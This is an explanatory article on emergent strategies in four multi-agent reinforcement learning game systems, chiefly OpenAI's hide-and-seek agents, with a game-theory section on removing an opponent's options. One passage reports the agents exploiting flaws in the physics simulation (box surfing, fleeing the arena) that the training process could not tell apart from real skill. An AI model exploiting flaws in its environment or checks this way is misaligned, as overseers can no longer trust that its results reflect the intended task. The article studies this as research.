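# Emergent collective strategies in team-trained game-playing agents

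## The four systems and the terms used to compare them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a world they share. Researchers used it to build four well-known game-playing systems in 2018 and 2019. OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, trained agents for a game of hide-and-seek and a team called OpenAI Five for the video game Dota 2. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained agents for capture the flag and a system called AlphaStar for StarCraft II.

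Some of these agents learned strategies that no programmer had written. In hide-and-seek, hiders locked the ramps that seekers needed to climb into the hiders' shelter. In capture the flag, agents learned to wait in the enemy base for a flag to reappear. Researchers call such behaviour emergent, but the term fits some of the four systems much better than others, because AlphaStar began by imitating human games and OpenAI Five was rewarded directly for many of the things it learned to do.

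*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as specialists, each with observations, rewards and a training procedure fitted to one game. It contrasts them with general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which a current benchmark tests on unfamiliar games without written instructions. Although their game-playing results are old, the earlier systems are still worth studying for what they show about training. Their developers published the rewards, the hand-written rules and the use of human data in enough detail for a reader to trace where many of the behaviours came from.

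### Two guards at a door

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the function that turns what it has observed into its next action. In all four systems the policy is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers (1.6 million in the hide-and-seek agents, about 159 million in OpenAI Five). Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define the goal as maximizing the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely. The expected reward comes from a value function, also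 called a critic, which learns to predict future reward.

A small example shows what changes with two agents. Two guards must keep intruders out of a room for one minute. The room has one door and a heavy box at the far wall. If one guard holds the door while the other fetches the box and wedges it in the doorway, nobody gets in and the team scores 1. If both stay at the door, the intruders break through half the time, for an average score of 0. If both go for the box, they leave the door open and the team scores −1.

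With a team reward, each guard receives the team's score regardless of what that guard did. This encourages guards to help each other, since a guard who only holds the door is also rewarded for the box that the other one moved. It also makes learning noisy. If the guard at the door happened to face the wall during a successful round, that guard still receives 1, and training makes facing the wall a little more likely. The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of working out which actions deserve credit for a result, and it gets worse with more players and longer games.

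One efficient way to train a team is parameter sharing, in which copies of a single network control all the players and each copy acts on its own observations. As Amato (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, the data from every agent then updates the same network, which speeds up learning. But copies with identical observations choose each action with the same probability. If the guards stand side by side, see the same scene and each go for the box with probability p, the team's average score is 2p(1 − p) − p², or 2p − 3p². This is highest at p = 1/3, where the average is 1/3, while a pair that splits the jobs scores 1 every time. Amato mentions that copies can act differently because they see different things over time, or because designers add an index number to each agent's input.

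The guards also need opponents. In self-play, the intruders run on the same network as the guards or on an earlier version of it. Once the guards can wedge the door, intruders who keep trying it lose, while any who happen to find a way over the wall do better. The guards then face a new problem. An autocurriculum is a sequence of tasks like this, which competitors create for each other as they adapt. The guards and intruders play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or lose together, as when two shops both lose money in a price war.

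The last term is centralised training with decentralised execution. A guard at the door cannot see behind the wall, but the simulator holds the position of everything in the room. This approach uses that information during training, usually by showing it to the critic, while each policy sees only what its own player sees. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the critic may use information the policies lack because it plays no part once the agents act. Amato calls this approach the most common family of methods, says nobody has defined it formally, and counts as centralised any information or coordination in training that the agents lack in play. On that broad reading, parameter sharing also qualifies. A single controller for the whole team would avoid the split between training and play, but the number of joint actions grows quickly with team size. With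 ten actions each, two guards have 100 joint actions and five have 100,000.

### The four games

Hide-and-seek, the system in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), takes place in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders face one to three seekers, and each agent controls one body that can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each round lasts 240 steps. For the first 40 per cent, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, every hider receives +1 at each step if all hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Scores are added up over the round, and no winner is declared. Agents receive no reward for using boxes or ramps, yet play went through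 six stages of strategy and counter-strategy.

Dota 2 is a commercial video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, and each team defends a base in a corner of the map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base, called the ancient, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. Heroes collect gold from small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps and spend it on equipment. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), five copies of one network played the five heroes, each with an extra input indicating which hero it controlled. The network trained from June 2018 to April 2019, playing 80 per cent of its games against itself and the rest against its past versions. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. The match used a restricted form of Dota 2, with 17 of the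 117 heroes.

In capture the flag, two teams each have a base with a flag. A player scores by touching the enemy flag, carrying it home and running into the team's own flag, which must be in place. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they carry. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena with randomly generated maps. They trained 30 separate agents in two-against-two games and drew each game's four players from that population, so teammates ran on different networks. Each agent saw only the pixels of its first-person view and had no link to its teammate outside the game.

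StarCraft II is a war game between two players. Each gathers resources, constructs buildings, raises an army of up to hundreds of units and tries to win by destroying all of the other's buildings. One AlphaStar network commands a whole side, so it has no teammates. The "multi-agent" in the title of *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, refers to the league AlphaStar trained in, a stored population of current and past agents that supplied its opponents. AlphaStar's final versions ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players.

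| | Hide-and-seek | OpenAI Five | Capture the flag | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2018–2019 | 2018 | 2019 |
| Players per side | 1 to 3 | 5 | 2 in training | 1 |
| Networks per side | 1, the same for both teams | 1, in five copies | 2, from a population of 30 | 1 |
| Reward | Team reward for hiding or seeing at each step; −10 for straying too far outside the arena | Winning, plus payments for gold, buildings, survival and other events | 13 game events, with weights that a search tuned towards winning | Win, draw or loss, plus payments for following human strategies |
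| Human data used | None | Records of the items people buy, to vary purchases in training | None | 971,000 recorded games |
| Parts scripted by hand | None | Item purchases, order of ability upgrades, choice of items to carry, the courier | None | None in its tactics; a cap on its rate of actions |

The rewards in the reward row, other than those for the result of the game, are reward shaping, which means the agent is rewarded for intermediate events that the designers think useful. All four developers faced the problem that shaping addresses, which is that a single win or loss gives little information about thousands of earlier actions. This problem is milder in hide-and-seek because the agents score at every step after the head start. Jaderberg and colleagues used an automatic search to adjust how much each event was worth to each agent, copying the settings of agents that won more often.

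The systems also differed in what information the critic received. In hide-and-seek it received the full state of the arena, and in AlphaStar it received the opponent's observations as well as the player's own. Baker and colleagues found that when the hide-and-seek critic was limited to what the agent could see, with the same computing budget, play never got past the third of the six stages. Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar agents against a fixed set of opponents and measured an average win rate of 82 per cent when the critic had the opponent's information and 22 per cent when it did not. Each result comes from one game at one scale. Amato, reviewing the wider research, concludes that under mild assumptions a centralised critic has no theoretical advantage over separate ones, and that in practice it sometimes does worse. OpenAI Five had less need of a centralised critic for coordination,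 because teammates in Dota 2 share their vision and the five copies saw nearly the same thing.

### Kinds of strategy and where they come from

Resource denial means removing an opponent's access to something it could use, such as a tool, income or territory. The guards do this if they drag the intruders' ladder into the room. A control strategy holds a position, an object or an opponent to limit what the other side can do, as when a guard stands in the doorway. A joint strategy is a pattern of play whose success depends on what several agents do together. The plan with the box is a joint strategy because it fails unless one guard stays while the other goes.

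One move can fit more than one of these descriptions. In a simplified arena that Baker and colleagues also built, hiders pulled the ramp into their room and pushed boxes into the doorways, which both denied the seekers a tool and controlled the entrances. Resource denial does not require a team. When the researchers limited each side to one agent and kept the walls random, all six stages still appeared, including the one in which hiders lock the ramps. AlphaStar cannot have a joint strategy on the field, however well its units work together, because a single policy moves them all.

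A behaviour can have one of four origins. It is discovered if training alone produced it, rewarded if the designers gave a reward specifically for it, scripted if somebody coded it by hand, and demonstrated if the agent learned it from human play. "Emergent" is best kept for discovered behaviour. In the guards example, box-pushing would be rewarded if the guards received a bonus for each metre the box moved, and door-holding would be scripted if a line of code sent a guard to the doorway whenever an intruder came near. A network that first learned to copy recordings of human guards would show demonstrated behaviour.

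The sorting matters because similar strategies in different systems can have different origins. Locking the ramps in hide-and-seek is discovered, since the reward has no term for objects. Dota 2 players commonly deny resources by killing friendly creeps so that the enemy earns less from them. OpenAI Five did this too, but Berner and colleagues list a reward of 0.15 for each "deny", so the behaviour counts as rewarded. They also list a penalty of 0.15 for each second a hero spends in the wrong lane (lanes are the paths the creeps follow), so some of the team's spread across the map also counts as rewarded. A script controlled the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. AlphaStar's openings are at least partly demonstrated, because its training began with imitation and later rewarded it for matching building orders from human games.

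Some cases are hard to sort this way. All reinforcement learning depends on reward, so if any link to a reward made a behaviour "rewarded", no behaviour would count as discovered. The useful distinction is between rewarding the behaviour itself and rewarding only the end it serves. OpenAI Five earned points for destroying a tower, but no reward specified which heroes should gather for the attack, or when. The rules of a game also matter. Baker and colleagues supplied the lock, the ramps and the head start, and the hiders discovered a use for them.

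Retraining agents without one part of the training setup gives firmer evidence of its role than reading the list of rewards. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed the rewards for intermediate events. The agents still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, though they needed far more experience. They seemed to play the early game less well but still coordinated their fights near the end. Vinyals and colleagues ran the equivalent test by removing human data, and judged the data critical to AlphaStar's performance.

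## How the hide-and-seek agents learned to lock away tools

The reward in hide-and-seek depends only on who can see whom, so it is easier here than in the other three systems to tell what the agents discovered from what the designers rewarded. The arena is a square about 18 metres on each side, simulated by a physics engine (software that calculates how solid bodies move and collide). For each round, or episode, the program randomly chooses the team sizes and the layout, which has three to nine movable boxes (at least three of them long) as well as fixed walls and rooms.

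The agents are spheres. At each step, an agent can move or turn, grab the closest object in front of it, and lock an object in place, all at the same time. It receives the position and speed of objects and other agents only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks its view. Thirty range sensors around its body measure the distance to nearby surfaces, and it also receives the time left in the head start.

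The hiders' head start lasts 96 of the 240 steps. A hider can use that time to lock an object in place, and seekers cannot move it because only the hiders can undo the lock. The team reward of +1 or −1 per step begins after the head start.

### Connecting a lock to a reward

If a hider locks a ramp at step 20, the first points don't arrive until step 97. The reward isn't based directly on ramps or locks, so the hiders have to learn the connection between locking the ramp and the later points through training.

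Baker and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method from 2017. After a batch of games, it estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the game went after that action than the critic had predicted. The estimate is a weighted sum of surprises:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction of future reward from the situation at that step. The surprise δₜ is positive when things turn out better than the critic predicted. The two constants were γ = 0.998 and λ = 0.95. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. The training objective gives no extra benefit for moving an action's probability more than 20 per cent from its old value in one round of updates, which limits how much a lucky batch of games can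 change the policy.

With these constants, γλ is about 0.948, and 0.948⁷⁷ is about 0.016. A point scored at step 97 therefore adds almost nothing directly to the advantage of an action at step 20, so credit for that action has to come through the critic's predictions. Once the critic has learned from many games that hiders do well when the ramps are locked, its prediction rises as soon as the lock closes, which makes δ positive at that step. A critic limited to the hider's own view often has no information about whether the other ramp is locked or where the spare boxes are, so its prediction is less accurate. This is likely one reason agents trained with such a critic never got past the stage in which seekers use ramps.

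### The six stages

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. Running is a weak defence, because a seeker needs only a clear view of one hider to score against the whole team. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to use the head start to push boxes together or against existing walls, lock them and wait inside. Seekers could not move the boxes or see through them, so better chasing no longer helped.

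The seekers needed another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in. Ramp use is hard to learn by trial and error because a seeker gains nothing from moving a ramp unless it puts the ramp in the right place and climbs it.

The hiders adapted after only 10 million more episodes. During the head start, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena, locked them there, and built their shelter at a safe distance. They probably adapted quickly because they could already move and lock boxes and only had to do the same with ramps.

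Baker and colleagues had expected play to end there, but at about 380 million episodes the seekers found a way around the locks. A locked ramp cannot move, but a seeker can still climb it. Seekers brought a box to the edge of the arena, climbed the locked ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter, a strategy the researchers called box surfing. An agent in the simulation can move a box it is standing on, which a person on a crate cannot do. The agent can apply a force to itself even when it is not touching the ground, and any box it has grabbed moves with it.

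The hiders' last response to the seekers was to lock every box that the shelter did not need. This strategy appeared after 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which is based on interviews with the researchers. The hiders' score kept falling anyway. Baker and his co-authors think this was because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before locking all the boxes. They also doubt that the game in its current form has a seventh stage.

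Each strategy in this sequence helps only against an opponent who has learned the one before it. A hider that locked ramps during the first stage would waste part of the head start, since no seeker was using them yet. Nobody set ramp defence as a task, and it became useful only when the seekers began to climb. This is an autocurriculum, a term the researchers took from a 2019 manifesto by Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, who argued that competition and cooperation between agents push them out of stable habits and so lead to innovation.

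The episode counts for each stage put ramp locking at about 110 million episodes (25 + 75 + 10), but in a separate test of how scale affects training, the default settings took 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion steps over 34 hours) to reach the same stage. Baker and colleagues do not reconcile the figures. They probably mark different moments. The stage counts are round numbers for when a behaviour appeared, while a comparison of training times needs a fixed threshold for having reached a stage, and a new behaviour takes time to become regular. Chance differences between training runs could also account for some of the gap. Either figure is good enough to show the order of the stages and roughly how much training they took, but not to compare training methods that differ by 20 per cent.

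### Designed tools and discovered uses

Ramp locking counts as the agents' own discovery, even though the designers supplied the ramps and the ability to lock them. The stages differ in how directly they lead to reward. Seekers score for keeping a hider in view, and chasing is the obvious way to do that. Building a shelter is less directly rewarded. Locking a ramp is the least direct, because it doesn't make the hiders any less visible at the time and helps only by stopping the seekers from using the ramp later.

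In the simplified arena mentioned earlier, agents could lock boxes but not ramps, so the hiders kept the ramp from the seekers by pulling it into their room. This is good evidence that the hiders had learned the value of keeping ramps away from seekers, rather than just a habit of pressing the lock button near ramps.

Someone who puts ramps and walls in an arena can guess that agents will climb over the walls, and Quanta Magazine reports that the first four stages did not surprise the team. Box surfing did surprise them, and Bowen Baker told the magazine, "We were not expecting that to happen." OpenAI wrote in its post about the project that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies. Box surfing is the clearest case of discovery in the project, since the researchers could not have steered training towards a trick they did not know was possible.

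The surfing also exploits a flaw in the simulation. Baker and colleagues list it with other exploits, including hiders fleeing the arena behind a shield of boxes and agents taking advantage of inaccuracies in the physics. A penalty of −10 for going too far outside the arena discourages fleeing, but surfing remained possible. The same training process led agents to both ramp locking and errors in the software, and it had no mechanism for distinguishing the two.

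Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine, "I see no groundbreaking methods here," and asked whether the result was a surprise after Dota 2 and StarCraft II. He is right about the methods, which the researchers themselves call standard. But the reward in hide-and-seek differs from those in the larger games, and that difference leaves much less doubt about where the behaviour came from.

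### Would the agents have used tools without an opponent?

To find out how much of this came from competition, Baker and colleagues trained agents in the same arena with no game to play, rewarding them instead for novelty, a technique called intrinsic motivation. In the simplest version, the program counts visits to each situation and gives a reward of 0.1/√N on the Nth visit, which is 0.1 on the first and 0.01 on the hundredth.

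How much the agents moved the boxes depended on what counted as a situation. When the count covered only the boxes' positions, a lone agent moved them a great deal. When it also covered their rotation and speed, or everything that one to three agents could observe, the agents moved the boxes much less, because they could now find countless novel situations without moving a box anywhere useful. A more sophisticated novelty reward did only slightly better. Even the agents that moved objects most did so in what OpenAI called a seemingly undirected fashion, and they built no shelters.

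The comparison with novelty rewards supports the view that opponents directed what the agents learned. With novelty rewards, a designer has to choose which features of the world are interesting, while in hide-and-seek a box's position matters if it keeps a seeker out. But the comparison used a crude measure, how far agents and boxes moved, which does not show whether a movement had a purpose. It also covered only two kinds of novelty reward.

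### What the sequence depends on

The six stages appeared in all three main training runs, but only under certain conditions, including variety in the arena. The next table shows how many stages appeared as Baker and colleagues removed randomness from the arena while keeping the batch size fixed.

| Agents per side | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
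| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Walls had the largest effect. Lone agents went through all six stages in arenas with walls but never got past the second in arenas without them. In two of the three set-ups without walls, the hider built no shelter and instead ran about, keeping a box between itself and the seeker. Walls probably helped because they form part of a shelter, so a lone hider can finish the rest within 96 steps, whereas in an open arena it has to build every side itself.

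Whether agents learned to lock the ramps also depended on the amount of experience in each update. The default batch held 64,000 sequences of ten steps each. With half as many, agents needed about the same number of episodes to reach ramp locking, but more hours. With 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach it. The paper says that these runs "never converged", while OpenAI's post says only that they did not reach the stage in the allotted number of episodes, so a longer run might have succeeded.

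All six stages still appeared when each agent had its own network instead of a copy of a shared one, but they took more experience. Parameter sharing therefore sped up learning but was not the source of the strategies. Training needed drastically more experience when Baker and colleagues changed the minimum number of long boxes, or when each agent had its own lock that teammates could not undo. The agents discovered the strategies themselves, but it took careful design for them to do so within a practical amount of training.

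### How much of it was teamwork?

The hiders shared a reward and often divided the work, each bringing its own box to the building site. To measure this, Baker and colleagues counted the boxes that hiders locked during the head start in the last stage, when the aim is to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

The researchers interpret this as a division of labour that achieves what a smaller team could not, but the number of locked boxes does not distinguish coordination from having more hiders. Two hiders who ignored each other would also lock more boxes than one. A team of three locked only about a third more than a lone hider, though this may be partly because an arena holds at most nine boxes and a lone hider can lock several of them.

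The table above holds better evidence, although the researchers do not present it that way. Without walls and with random starting positions, lone hiders only used boxes as movable shields, while teams of up to three went on to build shelters and defend them against ramps. Under those conditions, building a shelter seems to be a joint strategy, or at least one that a single hider could not learn. Lone hiders without walls did reach the ordinary second stage when their starting positions were fixed. Two hiders coordinated in a recorded game from the simplified arena. One pulled the ramp into the room while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate, who used it to close a door. The researchers selected this example and do not report how often such handovers happened.

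### Guarding the food by trapping the thieves

Baker and colleagues also changed the aim of the game to see whether the agents would learn other strategies. In one version, hiders received extra points for eating food in the middle of the arena, but only while all the hiders were out of sight. They learned to build their shelter around the food. In another version, each piece of food vanished when a hider ate it, and a new piece appeared elsewhere in a central square. Three hiders with eight long boxes learned to fence off the whole square when its sides were a fifth as long as the arena's. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

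The most surprising result came from a version without hiding. The arena was an empty walled space with 50 pieces of food scattered over a large central square, two-thirds the size of the arena. Two seekers tried to collect the food, and three hiders with seven long boxes tried to protect it. Each piece collected gave every seeker 3 points and took 3 from every hider. An episode lasted 200 steps. Only the hiders could move during the first 100, both sides during the next 40, and only the seekers during the last 60. After the first 100 steps, hiders also lost a point whenever they came too close to the outer wall, a rule meant to keep them near the food.

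The designers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders had learned to trap the seekers instead. The seekers could not move themselves during the head start, but their bodies were still solid, so two hiders pushed them across the floor into a corner. The third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a long box and closed off the corner without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders also learned to use two long boxes so that the seekers could not escape.

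Trapping the seekers in a corner was an efficient solution under these rules. The protection had to hold for 60 steps without any hider moving, so it had to be a barrier. Hiders with eight boxes had already given up on fencing a square a quarter as wide as the arena, so fencing this much larger area with seven seems infeasible. Two seekers in a corner take up very little space, and the arena's walls close two of the sides. A secure trap also protects all the food, wherever it lies.

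The researchers then varied the penalty for approaching the wall. Without it, the trap appeared after half as much experience, and one hider stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied for the whole episode, including the head start, the trap took twice as much experience to appear. In that version, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box as a pole to push the seekers away. In every case, the hiders trapped the seekers in a corner.

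In the terms used earlier, trapping the seekers is a control strategy aimed at the opponents themselves, while ramp locking is resource denial. The agents discovered both strategies. The trap also depended on the designers' decisions to freeze the seekers and to leave their bodies movable, neither of which was meant to encourage pushing them around.

### Later replications

The closest replication is by Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), whose paper *SRL* describes software that spreads reinforcement learning over thousands of processors. They used the same arena, network and training settings as the original, and their agents learned chasing, shelter building, ramp use and ramp locking in the same order. With a comparable hardware arrangement, they reached ramp locking up to three times faster than OpenAI, and up to five times faster when graphics processors ran the agents' networks. They also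 doubled the area of the arena but kept the episode length the same, so hiders had further to go in the same head start. Ramp locking still emerged, but took almost twice as long on the same hardware.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, reproduced the same four stages in a smaller arena with one room, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The hiders' average score per episode was about −20 while they could only run, rose to about 30 once they blocked the door, fell to about 25 when the seeker learned to use the ramp, and reached about 40 when they secured the ramp. The seeker's discovery lowered the hiders' score by only about 5 points, but that was enough to make ramp defence worth learning.

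Their method needed half as much experience as ordinary self-play. They explain the idea with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player must win n rounds in a row to score, and any loss or draw ends the game. If both players choose at random, the chance of scoring is (1/3)ⁿ, or 1 in 59,049 for ten rounds. A learner that starts from the first round has to play an enormous number of games before it gets a reward. If it starts from the last round instead, it wins one time in three and can learn what that round is worth before moving back to the one before it. The experience needed then grows in proportion to n instead of 3ⁿ.

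Ramp use is similar, because the seeker must find the ramp, move it to the wall, climb it and jump before it gets any reward. Chen and colleagues stored situations from earlier games and started 70 per cent of new games from them. They favoured situations where the critic's predictions were still changing or where its predictions for the two sides disagreed. Many games therefore began with hiders already inside the room while they were learning to build, or with the seeker close to the wall while it was learning to climb. The stages appeared sooner, but the agents no longer had to reach every starting point by themselves.

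*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) isolated one of these skills by training a single seeker to use a ramp against a hider that stayed fixed. After 25 million steps, the seeker's success rate ranged from 6 to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the training method. In the original project, seekers needed about 100 million episodes, or some 24 billion steps, before they used ramps. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that ramp climbing is quick to learn from suitable starting points. Because the hider did not adapt, the experiment reproduced the skill but not the arms race that led to the original sequence of strategies.

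In a looser repetition, *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) let their agents fly and left out the ramps, which flying agents would not need. They report chasing and shelter building, but their hiders received a reward for closing a door or window, so the shelter building was at least partly a rewarded behaviour rather than a discovered one. The hiders also trained on four levels of difficulty that the researchers had arranged by hand. Hiders who trained for 3.3 million steps without these levels learned only to run away.

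Kamal and colleagues also state that their hiders learned to build shelters in 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in OpenAI's project. But OpenAI's figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, so its hiders took about 6 billion steps. The true gap is far larger than Kamal and colleagues state, but their hiders had a direct reward for closing doors and an easier course of training, so the gap is weak evidence of how quickly agents discover the strategy.

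*An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) presents a rewritten version of hide-and-seek that runs thousands of arenas at once on a single graphics processor. It simulates 1.9 million steps a second, about 270 times as many as OpenAI's published simulator on a fast desktop processor. Shacklett and colleagues estimate that repeating the whole sequence, a run of 115 billion steps, would take about a day and a half on one such card, and that the first shelters and ramp use would appear in under four hours. They base this estimate on the simulator's speed and early training tests, and do not report carrying out the run.

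None of these five projects reports box surfing or the defence against it, so the evidence for the last two stages still comes from OpenAI's own runs. The first four stages have better support, though it is not fully independent, because Yi Wu, one of the original researchers, also worked on the projects of Mei and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. A fast simulator would make it practical to try to reproduce the last two stages, but it would have to copy the original's odd movement rule, because without it a seeker standing on a box cannot move the box.

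## Why taking options from an opponent pays

The hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena locked away ramps and boxes because doing so raised their score. In a zero-sum game, removing one of the opponent's options never lowers the score a player can guarantee, as long as the player gives up nothing to remove it. Hide-and-seek is zero-sum apart from the penalty for leaving the arena.

### The proof

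Suppose the seekers choose from a set of options, A. The hiders choose among plans of their own and may mix them, for example by building a fort in a quarter of the games and running away in the rest. Let u(x, a) be the hiders' average score when they use the mix x and the seekers choose option a. Cautious hiders judge a mix by its worst result, which is the smallest u(x, a) over all the options in A. The guaranteed value is the best of these worst results:

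v(A) = max over x of [ min over a in A of u(x, a) ]

The seekers could not push the score any lower by mixing their own options, because the score against a mixture is an average of the scores against its parts, and an average is never below its smallest term. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* uses this fact in stating the minimax theorem, which implies that a player in a zero-sum game loses nothing by choosing a mix first and revealing it. So v(A) is the score the hiders get when both sides play as well as they can, not just a pessimistic estimate.

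If the seekers lose some of the options in A, they are left with a smaller set B. For any mix the hiders play, the lowest score over B is at least as high as the lowest score over A, because every option in B is also in A. The hiders' best mix against A therefore still guarantees them at least v(A), and they may find a better one against B, so v(B) ≥ v(A).

Taking options from the seekers raises the game's value for the hiders only if the seekers needed at least one of those options to hold the hiders to the old score. Otherwise, the value stays the same.

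### An example with two tools

Suppose the hiders either build a fort or keep running, while the seekers chase, climb a ramp or surf on a box. The invented numbers below are the share of the game that the hiders stay hidden.

| | Seekers chase | Seekers use a ramp | Seekers surf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders build a fort | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hiders run | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the hiders build a fort in a share p of the games, they stay hidden 0.3 + 0.6p of the time against chasing, 0.6 − 0.4p against the ramp and 0.5 − 0.2p against surfing. When the seekers have all three options, the hiders do best at p = 0.25, where they stay hidden 0.45 of the time against both chasing and surfing. They would stay hidden 0.5 of the time against the ramp, so the seekers have no reason to use it.

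| Options left to the seekers | Share of games with a fort | Guaranteed value | Value after a cost of 0.05 per tool removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase, ramp, surf | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chase, surf | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Chase, ramp | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Chase | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Ramps and surfing are substitutes for the seekers, so taking away one achieves little while the other is available. Locking only the ramps gains nothing, because the seekers can still surf, and preventing only surfing gains 0.03. Removing both doubles the value, because a fort is then nearly safe.

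In the real experiment, hiders could benefit from locking the ramps long before they locked the spare boxes because the seekers had not yet learned to surf, and an option that the opponent has not discovered does no harm. In the example, the hiders' value is 0.48 against seekers who know only chasing and ramps, and locking the ramps raises it to 0.9. Once the seekers discover surfing, the value drops to 0.45, and the hiders have to remove that option too. These changes occur in the same order as the last four stages of the real game.

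### What removal costs

Hiders who drag a ramp to the edge of the arena lose time they could spend building a fort. To account for this, the last column of the table subtracts 0.05 from the hiders' score for each tool removed. With this penalty, locking the ramps alone or preventing surfing alone lowers their score, but doing both still raises it from 0.45 to 0.80. Removing tools helps the hiders if it raises their score, before the penalty, by more than the total penalty. Here the penalty must be below 0.03 for preventing surfing alone, and below 0.225 per tool for doing both.

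This is a problem for agents that learn by trial and error. When a hider tries only one of the two locks, the score falls and the hider becomes less likely to try it again, even though using both locks would raise the score a lot. The real hiders probably avoided this trap because they met the two threats one at a time, and each defence raised the score when they learned it.

A head start can also be too short. If a lone hider has time to lock only one tool, it can gain at most 0.03, not counting what it gives up to do so. Two hiders can lock one tool each and gain 0.45. The second hider adds far more than the first because locking one tool achieves little unless the other is locked too. This is consistent with Baker and colleagues' view that small teams ran out of time in the last stage.

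### When the opponent is a trading partner

In a general-sum game, a player who takes an option from an opponent can end up worse off. Suppose a weaver makes either a lot of cloth or a little, and a merchant either comes to buy or stays away. The first number in each cell is the weaver's profit and the second is the merchant's.

| | Merchant buys | Merchant stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver makes a lot | 5, 5 | −1, 0 |
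| Weaver makes a little | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |

The merchant earns more by buying, whatever the weaver does, so the weaver makes a lot of cloth and each earns 5. If the weaver blocks the road so that the merchant cannot come, the weaver's best choice is to make a little cloth and earn 1, which is 4 less.

The inequality still holds here, because its proof doesn't assume a zero-sum game. With the road open, the weaver can guarantee only 1, by making a little cloth in case the merchant stays away, and with the road blocked the guarantee is still 1. But with the road open the weaver was actually earning 5, because the merchant wanted to buy and had no interest in driving the weaver's profit down. The zero-sum assumption makes the guarantee equal to the score a player can expect, and it doesn't apply to this game.

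Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, state that, in general, a player's guaranteed value never rises when the opponent gains strategies. The player's payoff at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, can rise. They also point out that adding a strategy the opponent would never use can lower the player's guaranteed value without changing the equilibrium payoffs. In the trading example, staying away is such a strategy for the merchant. Removing it would raise the weaver's guarantee from 1 to 5, but the weaver's profit would remain 5.

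Gaining options can even hurt the player who gains them. Leonardos and Melolidakis illustrate this with the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a sum from 2 to 100. In the usual version, both receive the lower sum, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. If the first player can only name 100, the second names 99 and the first receives 97. If the first player can also name 99, the second names 98 and the first receives 96. If both can name any sum in the range, each has a reason to undercut the other all the way down, and at the only equilibrium both receive 2.

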